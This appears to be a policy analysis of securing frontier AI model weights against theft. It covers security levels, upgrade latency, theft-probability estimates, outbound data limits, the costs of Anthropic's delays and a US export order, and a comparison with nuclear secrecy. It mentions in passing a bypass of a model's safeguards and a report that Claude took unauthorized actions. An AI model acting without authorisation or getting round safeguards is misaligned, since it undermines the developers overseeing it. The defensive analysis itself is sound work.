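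Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, unless the developer can show otherwise. Article 55 requires an adequate level of cybersecurity for such a model and its physical infrastructure. A developer can estimate the computing power before training or testing a model, so it can have the security ready when training starts. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, so the rule will sometimes require too much security for harmless models and miss dangerous ones trained more efficiently.

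The Act does not define "adequate". A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lets developers name the attackers that their security should stop. The list must include insiders and non-state outsiders, and developers must consider their models' current and likely future capabilities. Developers still have a good deal of freedom to decide whether to defend against foreign intelligence services.

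The Code exempts a model from these security commitments if it is less capable than some open-weight model. The theft of such a model should cause little extra harm, and if open-weight models keep improving at their current pace, many closed models could qualify within a year of release. Among these policies, only this exemption specifies when a developer may safely stop paying for security. The developer does not have to prove that its model is harmless, but it does have to compare capabilities correctly, because a closed model could be weaker overall but still better at one dangerous task.

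### What the companies have achieved

A written default protects weights only if the company meets it. The *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that security assessments had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Faisal, Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully" at SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

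Anthropic's objection has some merit. Outside assessors cannot see many of the controls that matter most, such as the approval process for access to weights, so they may rate a company too low. But they may also miss exceptions and bypasses, which Anthropic said in 2025 it still had to reduce. Without inside access, the rating is therefore less certain and could be either too low or too high.

For a dangerous model, it matters more whether either company could stop a capable state, and Anthropic largely agrees with its critics that neither could. According to Faisal, Anthropic said in a risk report published in August 2026 that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. Its security was still not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers using newly discovered software flaws, and the company added that no frontier developer could stop such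 attackers.

In 2025 Anthropic left states out of the attackers it planned its security against because it thought they would gain little from a model at the ASL-3 threshold. By August 2026 it was still leaving them out, while acknowledging that its security was inadequate. A company can reasonably ignore an attacker that can do little harm when choosing a security level, but an attacker it cannot yet stop remains part of the expected loss, and the company has to consider whether to make the model at all.

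Anthropic's current policy only recommends SL4 to the industry, so the company has not broken it by falling short of that level. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that the laboratories could do much more and should be required to, according to Mehta (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. A legal requirement would address the problem in the three-developer example, because no company would have to upgrade alone, but it would not by itself enable the companies to stop a leading state. Rosen therefore also called for the US government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise with them.

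## How fast security can be raised and how fast weights can be stolen

No company could reach a much higher security level overnight, even with a legal requirement and government help. This delay matters for the obvious alternative to strong security by default, which is to keep security modest until a model shows a dangerous ability and strengthen it then. That approach avoids paying to over-secure harmless models, but it works only if the developer can finish the upgrade before a thief takes the weights.

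### Upgrades that take days and upgrades that take years

Upgrade latency is the time from deciding on a higher security level to having it in place. It varies enormously between measures.

| Rough latency | Examples | Main cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Shorter access lists, approval by two people | Managers have to agree on the rule |
| Weeks or months | Limits on outbound data, monitoring | Engineers have to learn which traffic the company needs |
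| Years | Vetted staff, secure buildings, trusted chips | Hiring, construction and chip design |

RAND (2024) judged that AI companies could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year if they prioritised them. These included moving every copy of the weights onto a few monitored systems and paying outside specialists to simulate attacks. Defences against the most capable attackers might take five years, and RAND was unsure whether companies would start that work unless pressed. Bengio and colleagues also expect some improvements fairly quickly, but think securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years.

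The first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from March 2026, concentrates on measures that a developer must plan years ahead, such as the construction of secure buildings. The walls, floor and ceiling of a secure area must form an unbroken barrier, and shielding must block electromagnetic signals that could reveal what the computers are doing. Builders should install this shielding during the original construction wherever practicable.

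AI chips are another slow component. At SL5, they have to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the surrounding computer or can physically tamper with the hardware. The manufacturer must design in these protections before production, so a developer has to request them years in advance. According to the standard, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relied on the computer's main processor for some of them.

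Progress on such hardware has been slow. In 2024, RAND urgently recommended confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect weights while a model is running, but considered it harder than its other urgent recommendations. Two years later, the experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues still ranked it fourth among the most important tasks in AI security, and ranked developing a tamper-proof module for weights eighth.

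A developer also needs people it can trust inside these buildings. The SL5 Standard sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Only staff at the highest level may enter the secure areas unescorted, and at least two of them must be present. Vetting for the top two levels includes interviews with the employee and with people who know them. The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the standard, is unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough to stop a leading state. Developers may therefore need classified contracts or new laws as well.

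A developer reaches a security level only when it finishes the slowest measure that level requires. If it can change its access rules in three days, its network in three months and its buildings in three years, it needs three years to reach a level that requires all three changes. The quicker measures make theft harder in the meantime, but a capable thief can look for whatever remains unprotected.

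SL5 may arrive too late for the first models that need it. The Task Force's target is 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the current path, AI research will probably be automated before any developer reaches SL5. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, warns that protection against hostile states would still be years away even if national security depended on it tomorrow.

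Both organisations are arguing for faster work on SL5, but Anthropic's own dates raise the same concern. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Its target date for broadly strengthening its internal systems is 1 July 2027.

Estimates of how long it takes to raise security can change quickly. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had prototyped doing its main work under extreme security and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The prototype mainly tested how much the security would slow people down, and Anthropic had not focused on physical protection to match. It had postponed the target date from May to September to work on more general security improvements first. The time needed therefore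 depends partly on how many other upgrades the same staff have to work on.

### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which a dangerous model exists under too little security. If the developer recognises the danger immediately, the window is as long as the upgrade latency. If the risk of theft also stays constant, then:

Theft probability = 1 − exp(−monthly risk × months of latency)

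The exponential term is the probability that no theft happens during the window. It shrinks as the latency grows because each additional month adds another chance of theft. The monthly risks in this table are invented.

| Upgrade latency | Monthly risk of 0.5% | Monthly risk of 3% | Monthly risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1% | 6% | 18% |
| 6 months | 3% | 16% | 45% |
| 12 months | 6% | 30% | 70% |
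| 60 months | 26% | 83% | over 99% |

Nobody knows the real monthly risk, but in all three columns, shortening the latency from twelve months to two makes a theft roughly four to six times less likely. So a developer can see that speed is valuable without knowing how likely a theft is.

Model weights can be exposed for longer than the security upgrade takes, because exposure begins when the model acquires the dangerous ability and the developer may need weeks of testing to notice it. If testing takes one month and the upgrade takes two, the weights are exposed for three months. At a monthly theft risk of 3%, the probability of theft is then about 9% rather than 6%.

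The extra harm from stealing a particular model also fades when open-weight models catch up, which has recently taken about four to seven months. An upgrade that takes a year may therefore protect later models but come too late to prevent most of the harm from a theft of the model that prompted it. The 60-month row is best read as the chance of at least one theft from a succession of dangerous models.

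The formula also does not account for an intruder who is already inside when the dangerous ability appears. The SL5 Standard is meant to stop operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, using access that a state has built up over decades. RAND expects capable attackers to know of several unreported software flaws at any time. Such an attacker could enter early and wait for a model worth stealing.

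Suppose there is a 5% chance that an intruder is already in place and takes the weights at once. The formula becomes:

Theft probability = 1 − 0.95 × exp(−monthly risk × months of latency)

With a monthly risk of 3% and a two-month latency, the probability of theft is about 11% instead of 6%. Even an instant upgrade would leave it at 5%. A high default level of security might have kept the intruder out or given the developer more time to find them, an advantage that even a very fast upgrade cannot match.

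### Making a theft slow enough to notice

Without a limit on outbound data, copying the weights may take only hours. A connection that carries 1 gigabit per second can transfer one terabyte (8 trillion bits) in about 2.2 hours. A limit on outbound data can extend the transfer to months.

| Outbound limit | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 10 days |
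| 10 gigabytes a day | 100 days |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 1,000 days |

How much this delay helps depends on how well the developer monitors its network. If monitoring has a 2% chance per day of detecting the transfer, a 2.2-hour transfer would almost always finish undetected, but a 100-day transfer would do so only 13% of the time.

Even an undetected thief would lose much of the benefit if copying the weights took a long time. In the earlier example of a six-month lead, the extra cybercrime after a theft cost $1 billion. If the thief had to wait 100 days for a complete copy, that cost would fall to about $0.2 billion, because open-weight models would have closed more than half of the gap by then.

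Anthropic planned to tighten its 2025 limits until theft would be very difficult even for an attacker who had already broken into much of the rest of its systems. The work had already made intruders easier to detect, because engineers had to find out how data left the company. Anthropic also saw the limits as preparation for isolated networks, which it thought might eventually be necessary.

The SL5 Standard goes further by requiring hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if nobody notices the attempt. Hardware enforcement takes longer to prepare than a software setting. RAND listed physical limits of this kind among the advanced measures that developers should start working on early.

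The method assumes that a model is much larger than the output it has to send each day. Ten gigabytes a day is enough for well over a billion words, which may be plenty for a model that only the developer's own researchers use. But a public service that sends a billion answers of 300 words each day transmits nearly two terabytes, more than the whole model in this example. Its limit would have to be far higher and would offer much less protection.

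This may help explain why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The SL5 Standard suggests ways to reduce the conflict between the limits and legitimate use, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the protected area. Systems that need a lot of data from the model can also run inside that area.

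Under the draft standard, larger transfers between protected sites still have to travel on encrypted physical storage, which could make it impractical to train one model across several data centres. The Task Force has not yet decided how low to set the limits, but wants them to depend on the size of the model and the attackers a developer expects.

Outbound limits slow only theft over the network, so the developer still needs guards, vetted staff and strict access rules.

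### Three responses to a jump in capability

A developer may have little warning before it needs stronger security, because a model's abilities can jump, as hacking ability did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. After a jump, the developer can keep working and accept the risk of theft while it improves security, or halt training or use of the model until the security is ready. It can also prepare beforehand by building the parts of its security that take longest and switching on the most burdensome procedures only when a model needs them.

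Halting work does not by itself protect existing weights. The developer also has to take them offline or delete them. Otherwise, it loses time while a thief can still reach the model.

The SL5 Task Force wants developers to prepare early, so that they can activate SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. A developer could build the secure rooms and order suitable chips in advance, but wait to impose rules such as the ban on interactive programming in the systems that hold the weights. Under that ban, staff must test all code and get it approved before running it there, which would slow down everyday research.

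An invented example compares the costs. A model is dangerous with probability 0.1, and its theft costs 1,000. The monthly risk of theft is 3% under weak security and zero under strong security. The slow components of strong security cost 15 and take a year to build. If the developer builds them in advance, it can activate strong security within two months. Running the burdensome procedures before the developer knows whether the model is dangerous costs 20. A pause costs 20 a month and keeps the weights offline and safe. The table leaves out the cost of strong security after the danger is known.

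| Plan | Cost if the model is harmless | Expected cost if it is dangerous | Overall expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then accept 12 months of exposure | 0 | 317 | 31.7 |
| Wait, then pause for 12 months | 0 | 255 | 25.5 |
| Build early, then accept 2 months of exposure | 15 | 73 | 20.8 |
| Build early, then pause for 2 months | 15 | 55 | **19.0** |
| Run full strong security from the start | 35 | 35 | 35.0 |

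Building security early reduces the cost of both too much and too little security. If the model turns out to be harmless, a developer that ran full security from the start has wasted 35, while one that built early but left the procedures off has wasted only 15. If the model proves dangerous, the developer that built early faces an expected cost of 55 with a short pause, compared with 255 for one that has to pause while it builds everything.

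With the other numbers fixed, building early has the lowest expected cost only if the probability of danger is between about 7% and 50%. Below that range, the developer should wait, and pause if necessary. Above it, the developer should run full security from the start, because it will probably need the procedures anyway.

This differs from the earlier finding that irreversible spending can favour starting with weak security, because that calculation assumed the developer could get protection as soon as it learned of the danger. That is impossible with a building that takes years to finish.

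A developer can limit possible waste by committing to slow components in stages. For example, it has to tell a chip manufacturer which features it will need before it can buy the chips, and this first step costs far less than the purchase. RAND normally recommends completing one security level before investing heavily in the next. But it advises a developer that must raise its security by several levels within a few years to start the slowest parts of the higher levels while it works on the lower ones.

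Some protections cannot wait until activation. If an attacker alters a chip during manufacture, the hidden weakness may let them bypass every protection the developer adds later. The same problem arises if someone plants a device in a secure building before the developer controls who enters. The developer therefore has to inspect equipment and protect the construction site from the beginning, even if it sets rules for everyday research later.

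The Task Force's goal is for developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months, but no developer has yet shown that it can. At a monthly risk of 3%, even a six-month delay carries a 16% chance of theft, and the delay may last as long as the model's lead over open-weight models. Before the whole company has to switch, Anthropic can use its isolated prototypes to learn which work becomes slow or impossible.

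The developer also has to decide quickly. If managers spend four months debating an ambiguous test result and activation takes another two, the weights are exposed for six months. Managers can avoid much of this delay by agreeing in advance which warning signs will trigger activation, and by choosing signs that should appear before the model becomes dangerous.

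## Which costs of strong security can be recovered

A developer may adopt strong security after a warning and later find that the model was harmless. It can then relax the security, but the case for starting with strong security depends on how much of its losses it can recover. A cost is recoverable here if relaxing security restores what the developer lost. Weeks of delay are not recoverable, because relaxing security ends the delay but does not restore the lost time.

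| Cost | What ends when security is relaxed | What may stay lost |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Wages and running costs | Special buildings and equipment |
| Research speed | The slow procedures | The weeks already lost |
| Staff | The rules that drove people away | Those who left or took other jobs |
| Outside testing | The barriers to testers | The chance to find faults before release |
| Safety research | The limits on access to the weights | Results that came too late to be useful |
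| Position in a race | The slowdown | The lead, unless the developer catches up |

### Money and equipment

A developer can replace the money it spends on guards with more from investors or customers, but it can't recover a lost month. Security spending therefore does lasting harm mainly when it leaves a developer without enough money to do something else in time. This is unlikely to happen to the richest developers. Anthropic, for example, raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). A smaller developer might have to choose between a secure data centre and its next training run.

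A purpose-built data centre is a sunk cost, but much other security work keeps its value even if the model that prompted it proves harmless. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems by the end of November 2026. Those repairs also protect the next model, which will probably be more capable, so a developer that over-secures one model has already done part of the work of securing another.

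### Anthropic's six-week delay

Time is harder to replace, and leading developers rarely give it up publicly for weight security. Anthropic did so in November 2026, when it delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

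Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), quoting the news site TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic planned to use the delay to build highly restricted computing clusters for training and running sensitive models, fix vulnerabilities, and replace software from outside suppliers with its own. It also planned to clean its training data to improve alignment.

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Constantin notes that they include several of the company's most senior leaders in model development. Dozens of others had moved in the preceding months.

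Weight security accounts for only part of this cost. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Both measures would have been necessary even if nobody could steal the weights. Amodei called them "costly delays" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

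During the delay, customers could still use all the current Claude models, including two that Anthropic had released on 9 November (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). So the company lost only the extra sales from having a better model six weeks earlier. At the annualised revenue of $65 billion that Cloutier and colleagues reported in August, six weeks of sales come to $7.5 billion. If a new model would have raised sales by 10%, an invented figure, the delay cost about $750 million, or less than 1% of what Anthropic had just raised from investors.

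Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay, which Amodei said would "make up some (but far from all) of the delay". Researchers who cannot start a large training run can still improve their methods, so the run may go better. This is an informed judgement, but Amodei gave no figures. He was also asking Congress to impose delays on the whole industry and had reason to show that Anthropic was making a sacrifice.

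The loss may also be smaller than six weeks. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post about the delay, a reader called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would now use its computers for the later stages of their training, as it would have anyway. Outsiders cannot check this without knowing the original schedule.

### Six weeks for the company, two or three days for the world

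Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay uses up almost half its lead.

By contrast, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates from its model of AI progress that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research.

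The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Amodei's is the cost to one company, whose next model will arrive later than planned while its competitors keep working. Lifland's is how much later dangerous AI will exist anywhere in the world. One company's delay hardly changes that date if its competitors are at a similar level.

Lifland presents the small effect as a shortcoming because the AI Futures Project wants AI development to slow down, but it is good news for weight security. Anthropic delayed the run mainly to protect the weights and improve alignment, and if the forecast is right, the company gained six weeks for that work while setting back overall AI progress by less than a week. The forecast does not cover how much the delay reduced the chance of theft, which is the benefit that has to justify the delay.

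Companies also have too little reason to delay, because a delay costs them more than it costs society. In the earlier example of losses that fall on outsiders, strong security cost the developer 40, while a theft cost the developer 300 and society as a whole 1,000. If 30 of the 40 is sales that move to competitors with similar products, strong security costs society only 10, because the competitors gain the other 30.

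| | Cost of strong security | Cost of a theft | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the developer | 40 | 300 | 13% |
| For society | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

The developer bears most of the cost of a delay but less than a third of the cost of a theft, which pushes it towards weak security. This imbalance is smaller when no competitor offers a good substitute, because a delay then harms customers too.

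### Procedures that slow everyday work

Strict procedures take up smaller amounts of time, but they do so every day. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its internal security, and that it had sped up this work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January. OpenAI reportedly kept much of its most valuable technology on isolated systems, required fingerprint scans for some rooms and blocked unapproved internet connections. It also restricted who could know about sensitive projects. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that colleagues belonged to the project before discussing it in shared offices.

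OpenAI could drop a rule about office conversations in a day, but if an engineer had spent a month on a problem that someone on the next team had already solved, that month would still be lost. Nobody may ever learn that the work was duplicated, so the lost time is easy to underestimate.

Most public discussion of these losses gives no numbers. Thiergart's phrase "prohibitive productivity costs" might mean a slowdown of 20% or of 60%, which would justify very different decisions. Anthropic's prototype of working under extreme security could provide a measured figure. Until developers publish such measurements, we can only calculate the total loss from an assumed slowdown. The percentages below are invented.

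| Slowdown | Time lost after six months | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 week | 3 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 12% | 3 weeks | 6 weeks | 19 weeks |
| 25% | 7 weeks | 13 weeks | 39 weeks |

A developer slowed by 12% thus loses as much time every year as Anthropic lost once to its delay. It may do better to stop once and build security that is easy to work with than to keep going under clumsy rules. The table also shows why security should be relaxed promptly. A 25% slowdown loses about seven weeks if a test clears the model after six months, but nine months if nobody is willing to relax the rules for three years.

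Restrictions on using a new model could be especially damaging, because developers now rely on their models for research. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures that AI writes 80% of the company's code, and that its typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, but an engineer without the best model clearly loses more now than in 2024.

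Lifland's forecasts support this. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. If Anthropic did this throughout the period in which AI increasingly speeds up AI research, Lifland expects it would push back the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Both effects are several times larger than that of the one-time, six-week delay in pretraining, partly because the 14-day wait applies to every new model.

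Anthropic adopted the wait to slow this process and to study its models, so it counts the lost time as a benefit. A developer that kept its researchers away from a new model only to protect the weights would suffer a similar loss without wanting it. It should therefore look for ways to let staff use a model without letting them copy it, such as the restricted interface that RAND requires at SL3.

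### Staff who move, leave or never join

A developer can recover from moving staff to security work if it plans for their return. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), product teams stopped developing new features during this period, and each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its previous work. The move delayed new features, but Anthropic kept the people who could build them.

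The later moves had no such end. Rojas writes that the dozens of employees Anthropic moved from its core research teams before November went "for the indefinite future". They can still go back, but the field changes every few months, so the longer they stay away, the more they will have to relearn.

Employees who resign are a more lasting loss, because they are hard to replace and take their knowledge with them. If the rules protecting its weights drive a good researcher to a competitor, a developer may lose some of its best training methods, and relaxing the rules later won't get them back.

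People who never apply are harder to count. US nuclear weapons laboratories had this problem after the Wen Ho Lee case. In March 1999, the Los Alamos laboratory dismissed Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist whom investigators suspected of giving warhead secrets to China. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He spent about nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling secret information. The judge apologised for his treatment.

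Meanwhile, Congress expanded lie-detector tests at the laboratories. Asian-American academic groups urged scientists not to apply for jobs there, and the *New York Times* reported in July 2000 that many scientists of Asian descent were staying away. That September, former members of Congress Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton reviewed Los Alamos for the energy secretary. They concluded that the Lee case, a wildfire and an investigation into missing hard drives had together badly damaged morale and productivity.

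It is hard to say how much of this was due to security. The fire was unrelated to security, and technology companies were hiring physicists at high salaries during the same years. Many scientists were angrier about what they saw as racial profiling than about locked doors or passwords. A developer could probably impose strict rules on everyone and lose fewer people than the laboratories did by appearing to suspect one group. But the case suggests that an employer's reputation can suffer faster than it recovers, and Lee's release could not bring back young physicists who had already taken jobs elsewhere.

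AI developers would be vulnerable to the same mistake because they depend on foreign researchers. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had 219 approvals for H-1B visas, which let US companies hire foreign specialists, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. Some of these people may have left, and other foreign employees have different visas, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many foreigners the company employs. Anthropic told investors that restrictive immigration policies could make it harder to recruit and keep qualified staff.

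### The order against foreign nationals

A brief episode in June 2026 showed what happens when a rule excludes people by nationality. On 12 June, the US government issued an export control order suspending access to Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

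The order covered staff because US export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The order did not mention American customers, but they lost access too. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

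Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the method exposed a few minor, known software flaws. It said that other public models could find these flaws without a bypass, and objected that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not judge whether the order was excessive.

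The government withdrew the order in stages. On 26 June, it allowed organisations on an approved list to use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the final letter, which also removed the restriction on foreigners inside the country.

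The order concerned misuse of the models rather than theft of their weights, but very strong weight security could exclude the same people. The SL5 Task Force thinks developers may need classified contracts to vet their staff, and the US government normally gives security clearances only to citizens. A developer might then have to keep many of its researchers away from its best model for years rather than 18 days.

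Anthropic quickly recovered most of what it lost in June. Customers could use the models again on 1 July, and foreign employees could return to working on them. The company's November sales suggest that those 18 days did no lasting commercial damage, although nobody knows how much it would have sold had the models stayed available.

Some effects lasted longer. Before the controls ended, Anthropic had to agree to look for security risks and cooperate with the government, according to DW, and the letter of 26 June mentions commitments about future releases. The government also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers because officials thought it had similar abilities, according to Fortune (2026). *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI companies and their customers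 to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality. A company that installs such checks may keep them after the order ends.

The order may also have made some computers less secure. Axios reports that the loss of the models weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies. If a hospital in an allied country left a flaw unpatched for 18 more days and a criminal used it during that time, restoring access on 1 July could not undo the attack. Too much security can therefore also cause irreversible harm, although a flaw left unpatched for a few weeks is likely to do much less damage than a stolen model.

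### Outside testing and safety research

Before Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government, Britain's AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to get past its safeguards. By Anthropic's description, the June order would have shut out AISI's British testers along with everyone else. If the order had come a month earlier, Anthropic would have had to release the model with less testing or wait.

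Developers can reduce this conflict by bringing testers inside the secured area instead of sending the model out. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to that of employees. Each additional person could steal the weights, but testers can do most of their work by querying the model, which does not require permission to copy them.

Other safety researchers study how a model works, so they need more than its answers. They look at what happens inside the network while it runs, and in some experiments they change the weights to see how the behaviour changes. A developer's own staff can do this on a restricted cluster, though more slowly. University researchers would usually have to use older or open-weight models, which are good enough for many questions about how neural networks function but not for finding out what is wrong with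 a particular new model.

Relaxing security later lets outsiders study the model, but their results may come too late. Finding a fault in December instead of March is of little use if the developer has sold access to millions of people since April and is about to replace the model. The delay also weakens the argument for starting with strong security, which depends on learning soon whether the model is dangerous. Access for testers and safety researchers is therefore one of the last things a developer should cut to protect its weights.

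### Whether a lost lead comes back

Developers worry most about costs that change their position relative to competitors. In a June 2026 report that Goldstein quotes, Anthropic wrote that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". The usual explanation is that progress compounds. A company with a better model can use it to improve the next one sooner, so a small delay might grow until the delayed company can no longer catch up.

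If two equal companies follow the same path and one stops for six weeks, it will reach every later milestone six weeks after the other, however steep the path becomes. Compounding increases the difference in capability that those six weeks make, but does not by itself lengthen the delay. Anthropic said in the same report that the length of tasks its models can reliably complete alone had been doubling about every four months. The table shows how much longer the leader's tasks would be if progress continued at that pace or sped up.

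| Time to double | Advantage of being six weeks ahead |
|---|---|
| 4 months | Tasks 27% longer |
| 2 months | Tasks 61% longer |
| 1 month | Tasks 160% longer |

A delay caused by strong security could do a company more harm later if it never makes up the time and progress speeds up. The delay may be decisive if the first company to automate AI research can use its lead to keep others behind. It will also grow if customers, investors and researchers move to the leader and stay there.

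Followers can often catch up faster than leaders advance, because they can read published research, hire people from the leading company and avoid its mistakes. Anthropic's history suggests that a company can give up time and stay near the front. Amodei writes that the company has often sacrificed revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission, yet it still completed a record share sale. But this is only one company, and developers that fell behind and never recovered would be less likely to write about it.

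A delay may also leave the companies' order unchanged if competitors slow down too. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, remarked that safety problems had delayed OpenAI about as long during the autumn.

The argument about a lost lead also applies to theft, since a foreign laboratory with the leading model would benefit from compounding progress too. Someone who thinks that losing six weeks could be permanent should be even more worried about losing seven months, which is roughly how far Chinese models have trailed US ones on average. If the lead is all that matters, the delay is worthwhile when:

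Reduction in the chance of theft > length of the delay / length of the lead a theft would cost

With a lead of seven months, a six-week delay (about 1.4 months) is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of theft by at least 20 percentage points. The threshold is 12 points with a lead of twelve months and 46 with a lead of three. These thresholds are high, especially if restricted clusters do little against a leading state, and they would be higher if a theft erased only part of the lead. But better security also protects later models and prevents misuse, which lowers the threshold.

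The comparison works better for a country than for a company. Anthropic's closest competitors are American companies that are unlikely to steal its weights, because Anthropic could sue them. Security therefore does little to protect its lead over OpenAI or Google, while a delay directly reduces that lead. For the United States, if one of several equally advanced companies stops for six weeks, the others maintain the country's full lead over China. But a theft from any of them could wipe out that lead.

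If all the leading US companies had to delay together, none would fall behind the others, but the US would lose six weeks of its lead over China. In return, as in the three-developer example, the joint effort would reduce the chance of theft much more than one company could alone.

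## What nuclear secrecy shows about security that is hard to relax

A developer can recover some of what it loses to strong security, but only if somebody decides to relax that security. Since 1946, US law has made a whole field of nuclear knowledge secret by default, and the government has had to decide what to release. It has released a great deal, but slowly, and it has spent heavily on guarding documents that many of its own officials thought harmless.

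### Information that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of information called Restricted Data, and the 1954 Act that replaced it kept the category. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy.

The National Academies' *A Description of the Current System* explains how Restricted Data differs from other government secrets. A military plan becomes secret when an official classifies it, whereas the Energy Department has interpreted the law to mean that Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, even if the person who worked it out has no connection with the government. A developer that copied this "born secret" rule would put every new model at its highest security level on the first day of training and leave it there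 until someone approved a lower one.

U.S. law (*42 U.S.C. § 2162*) requires the government to keep Restricted Data under continuous review and to release whatever it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". But under the 1997 version of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Generation and Review of Documents Containing Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data*, a document has no date for automatic release and stays secret until an authorised person acts.

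Much therefore depends on what counts as undue risk. The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) found that Cold War officials had judged it with "a mind-set of absolute risk avoidance" and tried to counter even the remotest threat. In the break-even formula, this means they treated any probability of danger above zero as enough to justify secrecy. Anyone who wanted to release information had to show that it was safe. The council recommended instead that officials should have to justify keeping it secret.

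Judges have rarely corrected excessive secrecy. Courts tend to defer to the government about secrets because they doubt their own expertise. The National Research Council thought it was unclear whether a court could examine the merits of a decision about Restricted Data at all.

The rules have since moved some way towards the council's advice. The 2026 text of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* bars the Energy Department's classification director from classifying new information if there is significant doubt about the need. Only the energy secretary or deputy secretary can classify information that a private person has produced, and the department must announce publicly that it has done so. Detailed weapon designs are presumed secret, while basic science and civilian power reactors are presumed open. But the rule about doubt covers only the first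 decision to classify, so it does not release information that is already secret.

The system has also outlasted its original purpose. According to the *Classification Policy Study*, which the Energy Department commissioned in 1992, the system dates from a time when the United States was trying to keep a nuclear monopoly. The Soviet Union ended that monopoly by testing a bomb in 1949, but Congress kept Restricted Data in the new law it passed in 1954.

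### The hydrogen bomb article

The best-known test of the law came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article about how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a political magazine. The magazine sent the draft to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical details. The department replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

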